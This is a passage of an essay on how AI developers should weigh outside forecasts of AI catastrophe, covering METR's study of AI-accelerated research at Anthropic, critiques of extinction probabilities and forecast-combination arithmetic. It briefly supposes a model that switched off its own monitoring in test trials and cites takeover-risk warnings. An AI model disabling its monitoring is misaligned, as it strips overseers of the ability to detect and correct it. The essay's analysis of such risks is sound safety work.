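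After METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues announced on 10 November that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given only even odds of one before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest influence on the change in their forecasts.

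Once METR's figures were public, the group could infer a great deal from them. METR had guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress ran at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which gives the speed-up of 1.7 times that had surprised the group. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of projecting it forward:

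| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a speed-up of 1.7 times | February 2027 (median) |

Cotra worked from the public version of the report and did not need access to Anthropic's models or its redacted data. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Cotra compared this definition with METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.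 A few reliable measurements may help outsiders more than months of using a company's models.

The group had some inside evidence before November but discounted it. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff had estimated that AI made their coding about four times as fast. Kokotajlo's median estimate in August was only twice as fast. He thought the staff were probably overestimating, and an earlier METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR believed that figure was too low. The group was not sure why its model had failed, so discounting the inside evidence may explain only part of the failure.

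It was reasonable to be wary of the staff's reports. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research. Enthusiastic employees might report such a speed-up 90 per cent of the time when it is real and 60 per cent of the time when it is not. Their report should raise the forecaster's estimate only to 27 per cent. If an independent evaluator would report a speed-up 90 per cent of the time when it is real but only 10 per cent of the time when there is none, the evaluator's report should raise the estimate to 69 per cent. This may be why METR's report changed the estimates of forecasters whom the companies' own statements had not swayed. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it did accept free use of the company's models.

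The group may also have reacted too strongly to one report. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when it included all developers' models. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because its data understated Anthropic's earlier capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Other readers drew different conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as now expecting superintelligence by 2030, but notes that many people remained sceptical.

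In this case, the private evidence pointed towards more danger. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Cotra as saying that METR's report, taken naively, implied much shorter timelines than most external researchers had projected. A developer that had adopted the AI Futures Project's August forecast would have thought it had more time than the November evidence suggested. Giving little weight to outsiders can therefore make a developer more cautious.

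### Secrecy, fairness and accuracy

Outsiders can reply that developers are to blame for what outsiders don't know. Eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind made a related complaint in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and limitations, and could not be relied on to share it voluntarily (reported in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*). They explained that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

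The signatories wanted employees to be free to take their concerns to the public until a better process existed. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Kokotajlo, who signed by name after leaving, had been limited in what he could say publicly about AI's future while he worked there. Two of the signatories now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI, a whistleblowing organisation, so the group was not simply hostile to the industry.

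The same issue came up in the British parliament in December 2026. A House of Commons committee had asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for it by 11 December.

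A developer that withholds evidence cannot fairly dismiss its critics as uninformed. Legislators have good reason to hold the secrecy against the company, because otherwise every developer would gain by hiding whatever looked bad. But the secrecy does not make the critics' estimates more accurate. When a developer's leaders decide what they themselves believe, they should take into account the facts that they know and outsiders don't.

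They should also be able to name those facts and say which conclusion they support. If they cannot name a result that would change an informed critic's mind, the disagreement probably does not come from missing evidence. Leaders can also misread their own evidence. Brinsa recounts that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in Anthropic's private August report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than Anthropic's public statement that the factor was below two. METR could make that criticism only because Anthropic had let it see the figures.

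*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed in September that developers give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do so. If the companies provide this access, they will have much less reason to discount those evaluators' judgements as uninformed, though they could still discount the judgements of forecasters who work from the news on those grounds.

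## The case for weighing outsiders' evidence and arguments but not their probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that anyone's probability of catastrophe is worth correcting for bias or missing information. The best-known statement of their view is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They point out that everyone would ask for the evidence if someone announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, but they think people forget to ask when the subject is AI.

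Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained probability is not a reason. They add that forecasts may still help companies. A developer that holds back its own product coerces nobody, so the demand for public justification hardly applies to it. But their other claim, that nobody has good grounds for the numbers, applies to everyone who uses them, including insiders. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up such numbers, and one of those he quotes is from Hubinger, who works at Anthropic. A developer that took this view seriously would stop relying on its own headline probability as well as its critics', which is not what those who favor giving outsiders little weight recommend.

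### Three ways to justify a number

A forecaster can defend a probability with past frequencies, a model of how the event would happen, or her own skilled judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI catastrophe.

People have tried to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether its makers would lose control of it, and those are the main things in doubt. Insurers have closer precedents. They estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20 per cent or so depending on which drivers they count as similar. Political events are harder to match, but some precedents are still relevant. No country had left the euro by 2015,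 but someone forecasting a Greek exit could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from treaties.

Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have a good model. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests and some physics show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some forecasts assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier and has no bearing on loss of control. The AI Futures Project has since built detailed models of AI speeding up its own development, and *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* offers them as part of the group's answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. But a model of how fast AI will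 improve doesn't show whether people could control the result, and the group's August 2026 forecasts badly underestimated even the speed.

Splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities doesn't remove the guesswork. If each of three guesses could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 27 times too high or too low. The steps may also depend on each other. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, recalls that in 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver probably overlooked that a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones.

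That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Months of debate did little to bring participants' estimates closer. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation, for example that AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the earth alone.

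The wording of a question can change the answer even more. titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which college graduates gave a median chance of 2 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. It would not be sensible to average two answers this far apart, though practised forecasters may be less affected by wording than the public.

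### Why a track record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is not enough reason to trust a probability she cannot explain. For example, a record of predicting elections correctly would not make someone credible about aliens. They also argue that ordinary scoring can hardly detect a habit of overestimating the probability of rare events.

Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below *e* = 0.01. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on a fraction *e* of events. On those events, the exact forecaster's average advantage under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, is proportional to *e*, so her average advantage across all events is proportional to *e*². Random variation in the average of *N* scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so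 it takes roughly 1/*e*⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to be confident that she is better.

This figure is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of them about rare events. If both answered the same thousand or so questions about events with true probabilities below 1 per cent, the exact forecaster would usually score better. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. But passing such a test on volcanoes and political upsets would not show that a forecaster could judge the risk from AI.

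They also don't think that pooling opinions solves the problem, since most forecasters may share the same biases. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that only report what a group of researchers believes. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites one such survey, of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The survey is good evidence for Alexander's point that fear of AI is not a marketing trick by the companies, but much weaker evidence that the chance really is 10 per cent. Alexander's own estimate is 25 to 30 per cent. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who answered him in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points", as Robbins (2026) recounts in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker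 Brawl*.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor would use instead

Narayanan and Kapoor do want forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because these come true or fail soon enough to show who forecasts well. They trust technical forecasts more than social ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed the wrong way.

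On catastrophe itself, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather look for evidence. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero and further research could settle that. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic loss of control over AI in the same category. While the uncertainty lasts, they favour measures that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turned out to be wrong. In May 2026, they argued in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated ones.

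*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says that his and Kapoor's approach holds unless progress jumps suddenly, for instance because AI starts to improve itself. On 10 November 2026, the day the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will test directly for such a jump. In the organisation's first trials, AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. The rejections seem to conflict with METR's finding that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, although a tool can speed up researchers without being able to do their whole job. A developer that followed Narayanan and Kapoor would study both results and set aside the forecasts that either group drew from them.

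### Acting on the evidence without the number

Suppose an outside tester reports that an unreleased model switched off its own monitoring in 6 of 200 trials, and puts the chance of the model causing a catastrophe at 5 per cent. The developer can respond to her evidence by repeating the trials, finding the cause, fixing it and testing again. If it also raised its own estimate merely because hers was 5 per cent, it would be deferring to her probability and could be counting the same evidence twice, since the trials may be why she chose that figure.

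An outside forecaster's probability would still be useful if it reflected things she knew but could not share or put into words. That depends on whether she would have given a different probability if the danger had been different. A good weather forecaster passes this test because she gives higher chances of rain before wet days than before dry ones. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect deny that anyone has passed it for human extinction.

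Paul Christiano's warning in November 2026 shows that a message can keep much of its content without its probabilities. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, so he is only partly an outsider, though he was speaking as a private citizen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano also sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies proceed as fast as they can.

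Without those figures, Christiano's argument is that China could steal a company's models and research secrets while AI was rapidly improving itself. The company could then no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its own models going wrong. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect the models and secrets they already have. A developer can check part of this argument by hiring skilled attackers to try to steal its models, and fix the weaknesses they find.

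Better security would be worthwhile even if superintelligence were twenty years away, but halting algorithmic research now makes sense only if superintelligence may come soon. A developer that ignored Christiano's estimate, and had no other, would therefore have reason to follow his advice on security but not his advice to halt research.

### Where the replies succeed

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who then worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that everyone acts on some estimate, whether or not they state it. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and asks by how much.

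A developer's launch decision shows why she is right. Suppose launching a system would benefit the world by 1 unit and a catastrophe would harm it by 10,000. Launching is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. A developer that launches is acting as if the added risk is below that, even if its leaders refuse to discuss probabilities.

They may not need a precise figure, though. Suppose a security measure costs 0.01 units and would halve the added risk. The measure is worth adopting if that risk is above 1 in 500,000, so someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100 and someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 should both want it, even though they would still disagree about the launch.

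People who disagree deeply about AI have agreed on safety measures without agreeing on probabilities. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose expectations for the coming decades are very different from theirs. They all wanted independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and developers to treat every system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may not share its makers' aims. But they did not settle whether to restrict AI development. That step would be far more expensive, and the case for it depends much more on the size of the risk.

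Ignoring forecasters' probabilities also does not make a decision neutral. One reader of the 2024 essay objected that if policies should help even when the risk is negligible, they should also help when it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions take away people's freedom. That reasoning gives little support to a developer, whose launch may endanger people who never agreed to it.

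Hickman's defence of skilled judgement rests on a real success, the Metaculus forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, *Foreign Policy* ran an article arguing that Russia probably would not invade. Metaculus forecasters that day gave a 34 per cent chance of an invasion before 2023. Their forecast reached 45 per cent on 28 January 2022 and 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

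The Ukraine case shows that forecasters can do well without a long list of near-identical events. But they had a lot of evidence, including Russia's earlier attack on Ukraine and its visible troop movements, and the outcome was known within weeks. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have much less evidence, and nobody has yet shown that forecasters who are accurate about next year's AI are also accurate about extinction.

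Mistakes are also easier to find in a forecast that uses numbers. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1 per cent chance to a cyberattack that cuts off America's power for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those figures are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. If this person had said only that catastrophe was "very unlikely" and that an attack would be "worrying", nobody could have caught the error. A developer should therefore ask its critics for their probabilities, and particularly for how a given test result would change them, even if it does not adopt those probabilities itself.

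A developer also cannot check every argument it receives. Its staff may not have time to repeat hundreds of experiments, and the people best able to judge a claim about engineered viruses may all work elsewhere. If its leaders act only on the arguments that persuade them, the optimism that led them to build AI may also lead them to reject good objections. At some point, they will have to accept an outsider's word that a flaw is real or that an argument is sound. This is still deference, but it is limited to narrow questions where the developer can check a sample of the answers and learn whom to trust.

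These replies do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main point about extinction. A developer has no good reason to average probabilities that range from a fraction of 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent and treat the result as a measurement. It can act on test results and sound arguments, and adopt cheap precautions that make sense at any probability in that range. When it faces an expensive choice that the evidence does not settle, such as whether to delay a launch, it has to judge the risk roughly. Its own guess is no better founded than an informed outsider's unless it can point to evidence the outsider lacks.

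## What the positions disagree about, shown in a calculation

People who favor giving outside estimates heavy or light weight could agree on how to combine two estimates and still reach opposite conclusions, because they hold different beliefs about the errors that developers and outsiders make. Economists have a standard method for turning such beliefs into a weight. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the 1969 example with which Bates and Granger started the subject. Two sets of monthly forecasts of airline traffic had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, but their average had a mean squared error of 150, because some of the errors cancelled out. A developer can therefore gain from an outsider's estimate even if its own is more accurate.

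### The weight that minimises error

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, here to base 10. A chance of 50 per cent has log odds of 0, 10 per cent has about −1, 1 per cent about −2 and 0.1 per cent about −3. An error of 1 in log odds means that the odds are ten times too high or too low, and an error of 0.5 means about three times. This scale suits rare disasters because percentage points can make a large error look small. Someone who says 0.1 per cent when the true chance is 1 per cent is off by less than one percentage point, but the danger is ten times what she thought.

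Suppose a developer's estimate contains noise of typical size *s*ᵢ and a bias of typical size *b*, and the developer doesn't know in which direction the bias runs. An outsider has noise of typical size *s*ₒ and no bias, and her errors are independent of the developer's. If the developer gives her estimate a weight of *w* and its own a weight of 1 − *w*, the expected squared error of the combination is

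(1 − *w*)²(*s*ᵢ² + *b*²) + *w*²*s*ₒ²

Giving the outsider more weight shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest when a slight change in *w* makes no difference to it, which happens when (1 − *w*)(*s*ᵢ² + *b*²) = *ws*ₒ². Solving for *w* gives

*w* = (*s*ᵢ² + *b*²) / (*s*ᵢ² + *b*² + *s*ₒ²)

This example sets *s*ᵢ = 0.5 and *s*ₒ = 1, which makes the outsider's estimate twice as noisy as the developer's because she sees less. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The last column of the table shows what the developer should believe if its own estimate is 1 per cent and the outsider's is 10 per cent.

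| Developer's bias (*b*) | The same bias as a factor in the odds | Weight on the outsider | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.33 | 2.2% |
| 0.87 | 7.4 | 0.50 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.56 | 3.7% |

Even a developer with no bias should give a fifth of the weight to an outsider whose estimates are twice as noisy as its own. But a developer should move most of the way towards a single outsider's estimate only if its own estimates are biased by more than a factor of about seven.

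The developer doesn't need to find the best weight exactly. With a bias of 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.50 if the developer ignores the outsider, 0.33 at the best weight, 0.36 at a weight of 0.2, and 0.375 at a weight of 0.5. Adopting the outsider's estimate outright would raise the error to 1.

### When the developer knows which way it errs

A developer that knows the size and direction of its bias should correct for it. If its log odds are always 0.5 too low, it should add 0.5, which turns an estimate of 1 per cent into 3.1 per cent. This correction removes the bias, so the outsider's weight falls back to 0.20, but the combined estimate is 3.9 per cent, higher than the 2.2 per cent in the table.

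*Are All Experts Equally Good?* (Ban and Mansour, 2018) compared stock-market analysts' forecasts of company earnings with the actual results, and found that the analysts differed only modestly in skill but had significant individual biases. Correcting for both improved accuracy by 20 to 30 per cent over the plain average. In the airline example, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* adjusts each month's combined forecast by half the previous month's error, which cuts the mean squared error from 150 to 103. Both corrections depend on a steady supply of outcomes, which a developer lacks for AI catastrophes.

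The argument that optimists are more likely to build AI implies which way a developer's estimate is biased, but not by how much. A developer that accepts it should raise its own estimate by its best guess at the bias, and count only the remaining uncertainty as *b*. If it guesses 0.5, give or take 0.3, then *b* is 0.3 and the outsider's weight is 0.25. So the argument is partly a reason for developers to correct their own estimates rather than defer. Supporters of giving outsiders heavy weight can answer that the people guessing the size of the bias are the same optimists, who will probably guess too low.

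### Biased outsiders and repeated errors

The outsider may be biased too. If her bias has a typical size of *c* and is unrelated to the developer's, *c*² is added to *s*ₒ² in the formula. With a developer's bias of 0.5, her weight falls from 0.33 to 0.29 if *c* is 0.5, and to 0.20 if *c* is 1. No choice of weight removes a bias they share, for example because both trust the same flawed safety test.

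A developer can also consult many outsiders. If each of *n* outsiders has noise *s*ₒ and any two of them have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average (its expected squared error, when they have no bias) is

*s*ₒ²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

With 100 independent outsiders, *ρ* is 0 and the variance is 0.01, so a developer with a bias of 0.5 should give them 98 per cent of the weight. If their errors correlate at 0.3, the variance rises to about 0.31 and the weight falls to 62 per cent. The 100 are then worth about as much as three independent outsiders. At the same correlation, ten outsiders would deserve 57 per cent and a million no more than 63 per cent. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived similar limits for sources with dependent errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and called the limits "remarkably low". Still, a crowd deserves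 much more weight than one outsider, so supporters of heavy weight can base their case partly on the number of outsiders, without assuming an enormous bias inside the companies.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), explains when a second opinion adds evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard from the guru learns nothing more by polling them. Even a follower who sometimes disagrees with the guru provides no evidence by agreeing if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

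Suppose an expert would call a system dangerous 80 per cent of the time if it was dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it was not. A developer that had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should raise it to 31 per cent when she warns of danger. If a colleague repeats nine out of ten of her warnings, whether or not they are correct, his agreement leaves the figure at 31 per cent. If he instead checks her reasons, and endorses 80 per cent of her correct warnings but only 40 per cent of her false ones, his agreement raises it to 47 per cent.

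According to Goldman, the colleague can earn this extra weight by running his own experiment or by looking for flaws in hers that she hadn't considered. Forecasters who shortened their timelines after reading METR's study of Anthropic mostly did neither. They may have drawn the right conclusion, but a developer that treated each of them as a separate confirmation would be counting METR's study several times.

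Averaging can also make an estimate too moderate. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision maker should combine estimates from experts who share some of their information. Suppose two outsiders both start at 10 per cent, and each then finds evidence that triples the odds, so both report 25 per cent. If they found the same evidence, 25 per cent is right. If they found different evidence, the odds should rise ninefold, to 50 per cent, which is higher than either outsider's estimate. A developer cannot tell from the two numbers which case applies, so it has to ask for the evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and use the weight formula only when it cannot get or assess that evidence.

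### Knowing more and reasoning better

People can deserve trust for different reasons. The philosopher Ned Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes a database expert, who has more information, from an analyst expert, who is better at judging what shared information implies. A developer's staff are usually the database experts on their own models, while a forecaster with a good record may be the better analyst. If so, the developer should want her to judge what its information implies.

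Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, explains how to defer to a forecaster when you know something she doesn't. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance of rain, but doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5 per cent or ignore her. If *P*′ is her probability function and *X* is your extra information, your probability for rain should be *P*′(rain | *X*), her probability for rain given *X*.

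A developer can often get this number without revealing its secret. It could ask forecasters for the chance of a dangerous capability within a year under each of five possible speed-ups in its research, and use the answer for the speed-up it has measured. This removes much of the outsiders' ignorance from *s*ₒ, so someone who favors giving outsiders little weight would have less reason to discount their forecasts. The method works only for facts the developer can put into a question, so it can't capture the feel for a model that staff get by working with it.

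Elga also argues that people should give equal weight to the view of a peer, meaning someone they think has the same evidence and equally good judgement. Otherwise they could conclude that their own judgement is better just by noting each disagreement and assuming that the other person was usually wrong. A developer would be reasoning this way if it inferred that outsiders have poor judgement because they are more worried than it is. It needs independent grounds for thinking their judgement is worse than its own.

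### Grounds for trusting an expert

Goldman lists five grounds a layperson can have for trusting one expert over another: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including formal credentials), evidence about their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson often cannot follow the arguments, but can notice whether one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman warns that polished debaters can give this impression without knowing more than their opponents. To show how interests can bias research, he cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit bodies and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have picked better drugs to study, so bias need not explain the whole gap.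 Goldman adds that a whole field can share a bias, for instance when its members exaggerate the strength of their evidence to win funding.

Goldman thinks an expert's record may be the best reason to trust them, because a layperson can check it without becoming an expert. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Laypeople can check a record this way only when the answers eventually become clear.

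AI developers know their own models well, but their leaders are much closer to laypeople on how terrorists choose weapons or how governments respond to emergencies, so the grounds they need for disagreeing with outside experts depend on the subject.

### Four questions and four weights

The table below applies the formula to different questions. The errors, in log odds, are again illustrative and include both noise and bias. The last column shows how far off the combined estimate would typically be.

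| Question | Developer's typical error | Outsiders' typical error | Weight on outsiders | Factor by which the combined odds typically miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI will be able to do next year | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| How a model behaves now, if outsiders lack access | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| How a model behaves now, if outsiders have access | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 2.1 |
| How much harm misuse will do | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 3.7 |
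| Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 11.5 |

Developers have better information than outsiders about next year's AI capabilities because they have already seen some of the systems that will determine them. Outsiders may still be better at analysis, and developers can test this more easily here than on the other questions, since everyone can compare the forecasts with what happened a year later. Developers should therefore give outside forecasts a low weight at first and raise it for forecasters whose measured accuracy justifies it.

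People can test a model's present behaviour. An outsider without access has to guess from published results, but one who can run her own experiments provides an independent check, which is what makes a second opinion valuable. She also has less to lose than the developer if the model fails. In the table, access raises the outsider's weight from 0.20 to 0.61, even though the developer's own error stays the same. Since the developer decides who gets access, it partly determines how much weight outsiders deserve.

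For harm from misuse, the developer and outside specialists each have part of the information. The developer knows what its model will explain and what users have tried to make it do. Biologists, police and security agencies know more about who wants to carry out an attack, which practical steps they usually fail at and how quickly others would respond. Credentials and experience of real outbreaks or investigations are good reasons to trust these specialists, though people who study a threat for a living may also benefit if it seems large. The developer could combine its own figure for what the model adds to an attacker's abilities with the specialists' figures for the later steps, instead of averaging two overall estimates.

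Few of Goldman's grounds help with catastrophe by 2100, because there is no record to check, many outsiders have read the same arguments, and the people with the best credentials disagree. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, points out that the usual models of deference fail when experts disagree. They require a person to adopt the expert's probability as her own, and nobody can adopt both 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Deferring also means treating experts as if they were well calibrated. Roussos defends this for weather forecasters and scientists whose errors run in no known direction, because they are often the best guide available. For human extinction, nobody can show which group, if any, is the best guide.

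The equal weight for catastrophe therefore reflects both sides' equal ignorance more than outsiders' skill. A combined estimate of 1 per cent, with a typical error of a factor of 11.5, would be compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.1 to 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the arithmetic and still say that the result is useless for an expensive decision. The developer can do somewhat better by splitting the question, trusting itself more on when dangerous systems will arrive and outsiders more on whether society could contain the damage.

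*Deference done better* offers a practical way to check such weights. It treats deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision using her opinions rather than your own. A developer's leaders could ask themselves whether they would let an evaluator's finding about hidden behaviour settle a launch decision, and whether they would let a forecaster's probability of extinction settle it. Many would probably answer yes to one and no to the other.

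### The facts in dispute

The 100 outsiders in the earlier example each have noise of 1, and their errors correlate at 0.3. If the developer has noise of 0.5, the outsiders deserve half the weight once the developer's bias reaches 0.24, which is an error of less than twofold in the odds. On these assumptions, a modest bias inside the companies is enough to support the heavy-weight position.

Each of the other disputed facts can raise that threshold substantially. If outsiders know so little that their noise is 2 rather than 1, the developer's bias would have to be nearly tenfold before they deserved half the weight. The threshold would be 3.6-fold if outsiders share a bias of 0.5, perhaps because worried people are more likely to study AI risk, and about fourfold if they repeat each other so much that their errors correlate at 0.6.

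The positions therefore disagree about how biased insiders are, how ignorant outsiders are, how biased outsiders are, and how much outsiders share each other's errors. Supporters of giving outsiders heavy weight believe the insiders' bias is large and the other three are small. Supporters of light weight mainly think outsiders are too ignorant, and may add that outsiders copy one another. Those who would set the probabilities aside think that for forecasts of catastrophe, nobody knows any of the four well enough to choose a weight.

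## Superforecasters and domain experts disagree about AI catastrophe

A developer that gives outsiders half the weight on the question of catastrophe still has to choose which outsiders to consult. Superforecasters and domain experts have debated AI with each other twice, for about four months in 2022 and eight weeks in 2023, and both times they still disagreed widely at the end.

### How the tournament worked

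The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Some of the institute's online summaries swap the two numbers, but the full report lists 80 experts by field.) Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general, so the AI experts' median comes from at most 32 people.

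Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Many people had been quoting the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates of such risks from his book *The Precipice*. Karger and his colleagues wanted estimates from a large group of people who had all answered the same questions. They spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years.

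Every participant forecast the chance of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered some of 45 shorter-term questions. At first they worked alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams to compare reasons and revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes.

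### Paying for forecasts that nobody can score

For the shorter-term questions, the institute set money aside to pay participants in 2024 and 2030 according to their accuracy. It used a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what she really believes. One such rule, the Brier score, charges her the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If she believes the chance is 3 per cent and reports *q*, her expected penalty is

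0.03(1 − *q*)² + 0.97*q*²

Her expected penalty is smallest when *q* is 3 per cent. But the rule gives her very little reason to be careful about rare events. If she reports 0.38 per cent instead of 3 per cent, her expected penalty rises by only about 0.0007. Even if each full point of penalty cost her $1,000, she would expect to lose only about 70 cents more.

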